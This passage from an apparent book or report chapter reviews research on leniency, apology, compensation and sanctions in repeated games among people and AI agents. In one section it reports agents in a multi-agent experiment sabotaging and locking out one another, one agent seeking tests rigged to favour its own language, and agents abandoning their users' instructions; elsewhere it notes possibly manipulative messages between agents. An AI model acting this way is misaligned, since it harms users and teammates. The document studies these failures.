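People forgive more when they know that accidents happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. In most sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

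Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players in games with errors cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without errors. The second range draws partly on earlier experiments with different payoffs and game lengths, so the fairest comparison is between sessions with the same payoffs, where cooperation was worth four times its cost.

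| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after a first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after starting to retaliate | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Cooperation fell measurably when errors were frequent, but not when they were rare. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which is not retaliating after a first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after having retaliated. Leniency was more common in their sessions, and many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time.

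Players using the most popular cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding. Some then retaliated for a round or two, while others never cooperated again. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used win-stay, lose-shift, even in sessions where theory favored it. Perhaps people find it odd to resume cooperation just because both sides have defected.

Waiting for a second defection has an advantage over forgiving at random because it requires more evidence before retaliation. The rule of Mahadew and Shock, which excused up to two defections in five rounds, works in a similar way. But Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row. Some of their players reported cooperating first and then defecting, hoping the partner would blame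 the computer.

Forgiveness also depended on what cooperation was worth. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, players were much quicker to retaliate, cooperated in 32% of rounds, and did best by always defecting.

### How language models respond to a defection

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Researchers usually infer a model's strategy from its moves in play instead. The team asked every question 50 times, with the same payoffs as above and neutral labels for the two moves. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

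| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After its partner exploited it | After it exploited its partner | After both defected | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

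Four of the five models never cooperated right after a partner exploited them. Llama did in 13 of 50 trials, a little below the limit of one in three. Llama's rate may be due more to luck than calculation, since Pal and colleagues set the models to give nearly the same answer every time.

Claude and GPT-5 always cooperated again after mutual defection. This is also a kind of forgiveness, but it comes too late to stop a feud. After a single error, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 playing by these answers would start taking turns defecting, as two Forgivers do. Two copies of GPT-4o would both defect until a rare double error restored cooperation.

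Pal and colleagues also showed the models the last two rounds instead of one. GPT-5 then behaved more contritely. When it had exploited its partner and been exploited in the next round, it accepted the retaliation and cooperated in 46 of 50 trials. The extra round did not help Claude. If two copies of Claude followed its answers after one accidental defection, they would enter a four-round cycle in which they never both cooperate.

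Changing one sentence in the prompt could change this behavior. None of the models cooperated after a partner exploited them when the researchers told them to maximize their own points. When told to be saints, four of the five always cooperated, which any defector could exploit. When told to "think about fair outcomes", Gemini gave 48 cooperative answers out of 50, and no other model gave more than 3. None of the prompts mentioned that moves can go wrong by accident, so a model that retaliated at once was not ignoring anything it had been told.

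That omission may matter. An early experiment in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Rewording the game did not help, but GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. The games lasted a known ten rounds, so standard game theory also recommends not forgiving. GPT-4 and the five models that Pal and colleagues tested are long out of date, so neither set of results is a reliable guide to how forgiving a current model would be. Still, telling a model that other players can make mistakes takes only one sentence and is worth trying with any model.

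### A test with deliberate errors

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to write plain-language strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. The models then turned the strategies into programs, which played each other for 1,000 rounds at a time. In half the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of accidentally turning into its opposite.

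The scores determined which types succeeded in a simulation of 12 players, where more successful types replaced less successful ones until one type was left. The simulation started with equal numbers of each type and ran 500 times for each combination of model and prompt. Averaged over the 12 combinations, errors reduced the share of runs in which the cooperative type took over from 48% to 37% and raised the aggressive type's share from 13% to 29%. Cooperative takeovers became less common in 11 of the 12 combinations. The largest drop, from 70% to 42%, was for strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini had written and then revised.

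Even with errors, aggressive players took over in slightly less than a third of the runs, the share expected by chance. But when they made up two thirds of the starting population, errors raised their average share of takeovers from 42% to 65%. Forgiveness seems to do more good than harm only when there are enough cooperative partners.

These programs could not ask what had happened or check a log, so the experiment tests the rules that models write beforehand. A live agent might do better or worse.

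### Long memories

A full record of past conduct helps a team work out what went wrong, but it can also make agents less willing to cooperate. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B had the sharpest fall, from cooperating 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds to 21% when it saw 80. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in that game, however much history they saw, and most of the loss of cooperation occurred in the other three games.

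Agents still needed some memory to cooperate, since those that saw no history usually defected. In the combinations where cooperation declined, it tended to peak at five rounds of history or fewer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content did the harm by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested this way, so old defections apparently kept influencing agents long after the events that caused them. Cooperation also generally declined less when models answered without written reasoning, perhaps because they used their reasoning to list past wrongs. When the researchers trained Mistral 7B on reasoning about future rounds, its cooperation in a game about trust rose from 35% to 100% when it could see 80 rounds of history, although all the training examples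 came from a different game.

A team should not falsify its records, but it can choose which of them an agent sees when deciding what to do next. B could keep A's whole log for investigations and use only the last few rounds and any unresolved breaches for daily work. Because a short window can hide a pattern, somebody should also review the full record periodically. For example, an agent that breaks one agreement a week will look reliable to a teammate that sees only the past three days.

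Liu and colleagues used mostly small or older models and did not add errors on purpose. Their experiment shows that long records can prolong a feud, but not how often an accident starts one.

### More than two members

The approaches described so far work best for pairs. With three members, a single error can do more damage, because withdrawing cooperation also hurts those who did nothing wrong. Suppose A, B and C contribute to something they share, and each cooperates only if both others cooperated in the previous round.

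| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by accident | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | Defects |

In round 3, B and C both retaliate against A, but each also sees the other defect. In round 4, they defect again in response to each other, although both had only been retaliating against A. Two tit-for-tat players would have taken turns defecting, but these three all keep defecting. One more error won't end this, because if one member cooperates by accident, the other two still see each other defect.

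A single response can cause the same confusion among coding agents. If B retaliates against A by changing the shared interface, C may mistake the change for a new breach unless B explains it.

Larger teams also have more accidents. If each member has a 5% chance of error per round, a team of two gets through 90% of rounds without an accident, a team of three 86%, and a team of ten only 60%. In a team of ten, a member that retaliates whenever another member defects would do so in 37% of rounds, even if everybody always meant to cooperate.

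The three-player game in the study by Liu and colleagues gives some evidence of how language models behave in this situation. Players chose how much to put into a common pool, so a player that held back hurt both of the others. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time when given two rounds of history and 4% when given 80. Llama 4 Scout fell from 83% to 46%, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed near 100% throughout. Replacing a short-memory agent with a long-memory one reduced the group's earnings. A short-memory agent grouped with two long-memory ones kept cooperating more than they did, by 33 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, so the most forgiving member contributed more than its share.

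A team could choose to respond only when several members defect in the same round. In the team of ten, a member that ignores a single defector would retaliate by mistake in about 7% of rounds instead of 37%, and a member that ignores two would do so in less than 1%. But then one or two members could defect in every round without anyone responding. In the fishery experiments by Kulshreshtha and colleagues, one member that kept defecting was enough to exhaust the resource. A large team that tolerates more accidents in this way also allows more free riding, unless its members can tell who defected and respond only to that member.

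## Apology, compensation and the return to cooperation

The rules for forgiving a breach mostly concern what B and C should do, but A can also help repair the damage. After changing the interface without notice, A can explain what happened, apologize, make up for the loss and behave differently from then on.

| | What A might do | What B and C gain |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Report that its notice failed to send, and point to the error in the log | Evidence about the cause, and perhaps a fault they can fix |
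| Apology | Admit that it owed them both notice, and promise to give it next time | Confirmation that A accepts the rule, and a new promise |
| Compensation | Rewrite the parts of C's code that assume the old format | Repair of some or all of the loss |
| Changed conduct | Announce its next changes before making them | Evidence of how A behaves now |

A can do any of these without the others. If it tells C only that the new format is faster, it has explained the change but has not admitted to a breach. If it quietly fixes C's code, C recovers its time but still doesn't know whether A will give notice next time.

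*An Account of Earned Forgiveness through Apology* treats forgiving as a commitment to stop holding a particular wrong against someone. On this account, compassion or self-preservation can justify forgiveness, but only an apology can earn it. B and C can resume cooperation without an apology, as generous tit-for-tat does. But an apology shows them whether A agrees that it broke the rule, which they cannot learn from the program's doubled speed.

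### Why words alone are easy to copy

A member that plans to break the agreement again can apologize just as easily as one that doesn't. O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that if teammates forgive such a member every time it apologizes, it can defect and apologize round after round. In *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) worked out how large a sacrifice an apology would have to require to prevent this.

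Suppose A earns 5 points for exploiting B and 3 for a round of cooperation, as in the earlier examples, but nothing once B stops working with it. Each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so A can expect nine more rounds. A has just exploited B, and B will continue only if A apologizes. The table shows what A can expect to gain by apologizing.

| Cost of the apology | If A will cooperate from now on | If A will exploit B again |
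|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gains 27 | Gains 45 |
| 10 | Gains 17 | Loses 5.5 |
| 30 | Loses 3 | Loses 25.5 |

When apologies are free, the repeat offender gains the most from them, because it can exploit B in all nine rounds and apologize each time. At a cost of 10, an apology buys it only a 90% chance of one more exploitation, worth 4.5 on average. A member that means to cooperate can still afford to pay because it expects 27 points from the rounds ahead. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's condition is that the cost a must satisfy

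benefit of one exploitation < a < benefit of a cooperative round × w / (1 − w),

where w is the chance of another round. Here, a must lie between 5 and 27. If w were only 0.5, A could expect just one more round, worth 3, and no cost would separate the two kinds of member. With these payoffs, w has to be above 0.625. An agent whose session is about to end therefore cannot easily prove its good faith by paying for an apology, since even a sincere agent would have too little to gain.

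The payment doesn't have to reach the victim to work as a signal. In one of Ohtsubo and Watanabe's experiments, participants learned that a partner had given them only 200 of 1,000 yen and then apologized. They judged the partner more sincere if it had paid a fee to send the apology, though none of the fee went to them, and they tended not to send a complaint. Still, a team gains more if A spends an hour repairing C's code than if A wastes the hour.

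Burdensome apologies also hurt honest members, who have to make them after every accident. O'Connor describes models in which apologies can be much less burdensome if they are even slightly hard to fake. Among AI agents, a log that A cannot alter might make apologies harder to fake, because a repeat offender could not easily produce an unread tool error to back up its apology.

All of this assumes that compensation requires the apologizing agent to give up something it values. An agent that must finish its own module by a deadline loses time it needs when it spends an hour on C's code. An agent with no other work, or one that ignores running costs, gives up little, although the person paying for it may lose money.

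An experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had taken longer than the app predicted supports the idea that payment matters (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019, *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*). Riders who got no apology for a late trip later spent 5% to 10% less than they otherwise would have. An emailed apology alone had little effect and sometimes made things worse. Adding a $5 coupon increased later spending, even after subtracting the coupon's cost, and the benefit was still detectable three months later. The same coupon did less when it arrived at a random time, so its cash value does not explain the whole effect.

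### How much an apology should cost

Ohtsubo and Watanabe's model covers a single apology. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) studied players who make agreements, sometimes break them by accident and can apologize repeatedly. They simulated a population of 100 players in which successful strategies spread by imitation.

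Before a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players could agree to cooperate in every round. A player that cooperated lost c, and its partner gained b. The agreement ended when either player defected, and the defector then owed its partner a penalty δ. Because moves sometimes failed, players could break an agreement they meant to keep.

Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements and kept them, but usually took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game once an agreement broke. The researchers then let a player that had defected keep the agreement alive by paying its partner an amount γ (gamma). Players that cooperated, paid for their own accidents and accepted payment for their partner's did best when

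c < γ < δ.

An apology had to cost more than cooperating but less than the penalty for ending the agreement. Within this range, cooperation was higher than with revenge alone.

The lower limit follows from the payoffs. In the main runs, c was 1, b was 2 and δ was 4. A player that cooperates with a cooperating partner earns 2 − 1 = 1 per round. If it defects and apologizes, it keeps c but gives up γ for the apology, so it earns 2 − γ. That is 1.5 when γ is 0.5, which makes defecting and apologizing every round better than cooperating, but only 0.5 when γ is 1.5. When γ was less than c, players that defected and apologized every round took over the population, and there was less cooperation than without apologies.

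The upper limit was less strict. With 10% of moves failing, players that apologized stayed ahead until γ reached about 7, well above the penalty of 4. An apology also preserves the agreement, which has value in later rounds, so a player may be willing to give up more than the penalty.

The minimum compensation needed to deter defection depends on what the defector saves, which may be less than its partner loses. At γ = 1.5, the defector no longer gains by defecting deliberately, but the partner is still 0.5 short of the 2 it was promised. Likewise, if A saves 20 minutes by skipping a notice and C loses an hour, half an hour of work on C's code is enough to ensure that A doesn't gain by making a habit of it. C would still be half an hour short, so the team has to decide separately whether A owes C the rest.

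When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let players choose how large an apology to offer and how large an apology to demand, players never benefited from demanding more than they would offer. Apologies mattered more when accidents were common and less when cooperation brought only a small gain.

The simulation automatically made every payment a player owed. A real team would need a way to make sure that A does the repair work it promised.

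### What language models do after apologizing

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents cooperate after they apologize. The researchers paired each of four models with a copy of itself: GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told each pair the result of a first round it had not played: both agents had cooperated, both had defected, or one had exploited the other. Each agent then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's decisions, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

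The study produced 8,640 records of this kind. In 7,680 of them, the prompt also described an invented earlier round and who had apologized after it. In another 480, an agent that apologized could offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral also apologized when its partner exploited it, and without the invented history it did so every time. The table shows what happened after an agent exploited its partner and apologized. The columns on free apologies come from the experiment without compensation.

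| Model | Free apology: agent cooperated | Free apology: partner cooperated | Paid compensation when it could | After paying: agent cooperated | After paying: partner cooperated | After paying: both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
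| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually kept their word after apologizing, but their partners often retaliated anyway. A free apology from Claude helped predict whether it would cooperate, which it did 73% of the time after apologizing and 41% of the time when it had exploited its partner and did not apologize. After both agents had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologized (49%) than if it did not (94%).

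Compensation did not make apologies reliable across models. Mistral always paid after exploiting its partner, yet both agents cooperated in only one of those 30 cases. When Claude paid, both agents cooperated in 3 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 when it apologized without paying. The best hint that payment can help comes from Gemini. When it apologized without paying, it cooperated in all 22 cases, but its partner defected in 18. When it paid, both agents cooperated in all eight cases.

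Because the agents chose whether to pay, even Gemini's results do not show that payment caused the cooperation. The transfers also did not affect any later score, so paying had only a nominal cost. This makes the experiment a weak test of the theory that costly apologies are more credible, because the theory requires the apologizer to lose something it values.

Some of the broken promises may have been misunderstandings, because the prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and some agents mixed them up. In one case, Claude apologized, took on two penalty points and proposed that both agents choose Option A so that both would do better. Both chose it and therefore defected. When Mistral had been exploited and could offer compensation, it apologized in all 30 cases, transferred nothing, recommended Option A and then chose it every time. Ufeoshi and colleagues cannot tell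 whether such messages were confused or manipulative. An agent can avoid this problem by naming the exact action it promises. "I will message you both before I change the lookup function" leaves less room for error than a promise to cooperate.

Claude was also more likely to apologize if earlier apologies had been mutual. After exploiting its partner, it apologized about 70% of the time if both had apologized in the previous round, and 23% of the time if only Claude had.

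Every pair consisted of two copies of the same model, so the partner's response also depended on how that model tends to behave. GPT-5.5 might get a different response if it apologized to Mistral. Each scenario also ended after one choice, so the study cannot show whether renewed cooperation would have lasted.

A small test suggests that an agent can repair cooperation without words. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two agents based on Gemini Pro act as competing producers in a market where the price fell as their total output rose. By round 5, each had settled on 3.75 units, the amount that gave them the highest joint profit. In round 6, the researchers made one of them produce 5.625, and the other raised its output to 5. In round 7, they cut the first producer's output to 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75.

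Yao, Chen and Zhang call the cut an apology. By their profit formula, it lowered the first producer's profit by about 6 points compared with normal cooperation and raised the other's by almost 5, so it also served as compensation. But they did not test whether just returning to 3.75 would have worked as well. They also report each reaction in the same round as the action that prompted it, although the players were supposed to move at the same time, so the order of events is unclear.

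### Repair without a prior plan

Agents may also need to repair relations when they never had an agreement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to convert the same Python program into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

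The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force, in which one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity, in which all but one gave up.
- Truce, in which all of them agreed on a resolution.
- No settlement within the four hours.

With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

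Explanations were especially important here because the agents had mistaken conflicting instructions for hostility. In many episodes that ended well, they worked out that the others were also following orders. They apologized in messages or shared files, removed the harmful code they had added and asked a human to step in. Anthropic did not test which of these steps led to the good outcomes. The high rate of truces also leaves out some damage, since agents running Mythos 5 or the related Mythos Preview sometimes locked the others out first and undid the lockout later.

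A truce between agents can also harm their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. The agents could forgive each other for the sabotage, but they had no authority to release one another from their users' instructions. Asking a human to decide avoids that problem.

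### How far later reliability restores trust

Changed conduct is harder to fake than an apology, but it takes time. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much trust changed conduct restores in a game where four agents each know one part of a password. An agent can spend a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents were copies of one model, and the fourth followed a script that set when it made mistakes. The scripted agent could not explain or apologize, so the others had to judge it by its results.

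The table shows the average number of checks per game, across all teammates. "No history" means agents remembered nothing from earlier games. In the last column, the scripted agent failed in the first game and was reliable in the next ten.

| Model | No history | Always reliable | One early failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
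| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

After the early failure, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked their teammate less than they would have checked a stranger, but more than they checked a teammate with a clean record. Sonnet checked, on average, as much as if the failure had never happened, while Gemini kept checking about as much as it would with a stranger. Two smaller models formed little trust even in a reliable teammate.

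One member's failure could also lead to more checks on members who did nothing wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini directed more of their checks at the agent that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the whole team. If B and C reacted to A's change as the Claude models did, they would also start checking each other's work.

The timing of failures also mattered. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the agent responsible, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen ran each schedule only ten times per model, but the results suggest that an agent that has just made a mistake should take extra care over its next few tasks.

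Another failure is worse if the member has promised to improve. In the Uber experiment, apologizing repeatedly after several late trips left the company worse off than apologizing less often would have. Halperin and colleagues suggest that an apology implies a promise to do better, so customers who receive one hold the company to a higher standard.

A should therefore promise only what it can deliver. If the rule about notice dropped out of its context window once, it can drop out again, even after an apology. Unless something else changes, A's promise to remember the rule may be an empty commitment of the kind Tang and colleagues studied. Before it apologizes, A can write the rule into a file that it reads at the start of every session, or set up a check that blocks interface changes until it has sent a notice. It can then tell B and C what it has done, and they can verify this without waiting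 for ten reliable rounds.

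## Sanctions, exclusion and binding agreements

Apologies and repairs depend on A's willingness to make them. If A keeps changing the interface without notice, B and C can impose a sanction, which is a penalty for deviating, such as a fine, worse tasks or removal from the team. They can also arrange the work so that another deviation does little harm, or make their agreements binding so that A cannot deviate.

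### How long a punishment has to last

A sanction deters A if A expects to lose more from it than it gains by deviating. With the payoffs used earlier, A gains 2 by defecting against a partner that cooperates, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Suppose B responds by defecting for n rounds, A defects in those rounds too, and both then go back to cooperating. Each punishment round costs A 2, because it gets 1 instead of 3. A weights each later round by the discount factor δ, so the punishment deters it if

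2(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) ≥ 2, that is, if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

One round is never enough because δ is less than 1, which makes A's loss smaller than its gain. Two rounds are enough when δ is at least about 0.62. If B never cooperates again, the sum becomes δ / (1 − δ) and the threshold falls to 0.5.

Longer punishments therefore deter players who are less patient, but they waste more rounds after an accidental failure. The last column of the table assumes that 5% of each player's actions fail, that both players notice every failure, and that failures during a punishment do not extend it. The thresholds in the middle column assume that no actions fail.

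| Rounds of mutual defection | Deters A if δ is at least | Share of rounds lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 9% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Permanent | 0.50 | Nearly all, in a long game |

Going from two rounds to five doubles the time lost and deters only those players whose δ lies between 0.51 and 0.62.

A single round of punishment can deter A if A accepts it by cooperating while B defects. A then gets 0 instead of 3, and that loss offsets the earlier gain of 2 whenever δ is at least two thirds. Contrite tit-for-tat needs only one retaliation because the player at fault keeps cooperating through it.

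B and C also have to notice the breach. If they notice only a share d of A's breaches, the sanction has to make A lose at least 1/d times what it gains from a breach. Suppose A saves 20 minutes by not announcing a change, and the others catch one unannounced change in four. The sanction then has to take at least 80 minutes from A. If an automatic check catches every unannounced change, 20 minutes is enough, and an honest member that forgets to announce a change loses an hour less.

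Punishment also has an upper limit, because it can harm the team more than the breach did. In two rounds of mutual defection, A and B lose 8 points between them, four times what A gained. The team avoids this loss if the threat works, but not if a member deviates by accident or ignores the threat. Once the breach has happened, A and B would both do better to skip the punishment, which makes the threat less credible.

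### Why members leave punishing to others

Withdrawing cooperation from A can also hurt C. Many experiments avoid this by letting a member pay to fine one other member, typically giving up one token to take away three. The punisher alone pays for the fine, though everyone benefits if the target behaves better.

Suppose B or C can stop A's next unannounced change by spending 20 minutes on a review, and each would lose 30 minutes if the change went ahead. Whoever does the review saves a net 10 minutes and the other saves 30, so each would prefer the other to do it. If the review takes 40 minutes, neither gains by doing it alone, although the team would save 20 minutes in total.

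Economists call a member that keeps its own agreements but leaves the punishing to others a second-order free rider. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, simulated players on a grid who copied more successful neighbors. If a player who contributes but never punishes earns Π, one who contributes and punishes earns

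Π − γN,

where γ is the cost of one fine and N is the number of defectors in the group. The punisher earns less wherever there is anybody to punish. When contributions brought a low return and a fine cost the punisher more than about 0.7 of a contribution, defectors took over.

Some of these punishers doubled both the fine and their own cost of imposing it, but only in certain groups. Doubling in groups where at least half the members cooperated drove out defectors at fines 10% to 20% lower than doubling in groups where fewer than half cooperated. Punishment may therefore do more good in a team that mostly keeps its agreements than in one that mostly breaks them, although these players only copied their neighbors and could not reason or talk.

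A team can avoid the free-rider problem by giving the job of punishing to one member or to software. Language models seem inclined to do this. *Internal vs. External* (2026) found that, in 30 runs where agents discussed rules for their own group, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that an overseer or the simulation would administer.

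### Punishment among people

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that people will pay to punish free riders and that this punishment sustains cooperation. People also come to prefer groups that allow punishment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which participants chose to move to a group with sanctions.

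Punishment can greatly increase contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a benchmark from human experiments in which each player had 20 tokens a round. In the final round, players contributed 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

But Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that participants in some societies punished generous contributors as well as free riders. Sanctions stop rewarding good conduct when contributors are punished too. Revenge may explain part of this behavior, because a free rider who has been fined can strike back at the cooperators who probably imposed the fine.

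The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. One feature she found in the lasting ones was graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offenses. Uncertainty about intentions is another reason to start small. Suppose 98% of members always mean to cooperate, the rest always mean to defect, and 5% of actions go wrong. The chance that a member meant to cooperate is 0.72 after one defection and 0.12 after two in a row. A mild first response does little harm if the breach was an accident, and by the time the team imposes a harsh one, it can be much surer that the member meant to defect.

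### Agents that punish broken contracts

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and negotiate before each turn, but do not have to keep their word. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues used it to test what happens when AI agents break agreements. Their agents at Google's DeepMind had learned to play from human games and reinforcement learning, and were not language models. Pairs of agents could agree on contracts for the next turn, either promising not to attack each other or fixing their exact moves.

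Agents that could negotiate contracts, and always kept them, won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. But agents that broke contracts whenever this looked to their advantage won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defenses. In the first, an agent stopped negotiating with a contract breaker for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the breakers' advantage, though they could still win more often when few players used the defense. In the second, an agent chose its moves to maximize

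its own chance of winning − α × the breaker's chance of winning,

with α set to 1, so that hurting the breaker counted as much as helping itself. When most of the players punished in this way, breakers won much less often than punishers did.

The researchers then tuned a breaker to do as well as possible against six punishers. It learned to wait until the gain from a breach was large and the others had little power left to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers. With the non-attack contracts, it turned on its partners at turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. The threat of retaliation weakens as the game nears its end, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

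Punishing also left the punishers worse off, so they had some incentive to stop. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn that this could gradually erode cooperation, and suggest that agents may need to meet again in later games or carry their reputations from one game to the next.

The result carries over best to agents with rival interests and precise agreements. Each Diplomacy contract specified which moves it allowed, and everyone saw the moves, so nobody had to argue about whether a player had broken one. Only one player can win, so hurting a rival can help the punisher. Punishment can also hurt the punisher when teammates depend on each other's work. For example, if B sabotages A's storage module, B's own search function stops working.

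### Punishment among language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the agent being punished. The researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could single out the same member twice. The table compares some of the models with people in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

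| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Models trained for extended reasoning contributed 5.4 to 12.6 tokens, while the others contributed 13.7 to 18.7. Some o1-mini agents wrote that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap may not hold for current ones.

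Punishment can also destroy much of the gain from cooperation. In the study, each punishment token destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The o3-mini agents with medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions. Their contributions created about 6.6 extra tokens per agent per round, and punishment destroyed more than half of that.

In Teo's experiment, punishment did not raise contributions. Groups of four agents played ten rounds using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without. Models of three sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest model clearly did the reverse. Revenge does not explain the punishment of high contributors, because agents punished in one round were hardly more likely to punish in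 the next. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

*Bias Cascade* (2026) reports one run with the opposite result. Without punishment, agents' contributions fell from 46% of what they had to nothing over five rounds, while with punishment they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, even though nobody punished anyone after the start. A single run can't show how often this happens, but it shows that punishment can work among language models.

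The results may conflict partly because cooperation without punishment differed between the experiments. In the successful run, cooperation would have collapsed without punishment, as it usually does among people. Teo's agents still contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the final round without punishment, so there was less decline to prevent. They also tended to hold their contributions steady or raise them over the ten rounds instead of adjusting to what the others did, so fines may have had less effect on them.

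People bring other habits to these games that a model may lack. Many will punish a free rider they will never meet again, so the threat is credible even when carrying it out doesn't benefit them. They also usually expect others to resent free riding before anyone has imposed a fine. A team that gives its agents the power to punish therefore can't assume that they will use it, punish the right member or respond to punishment. It should test this with the model and instructions it plans to use.

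### Eight ways to protect a market

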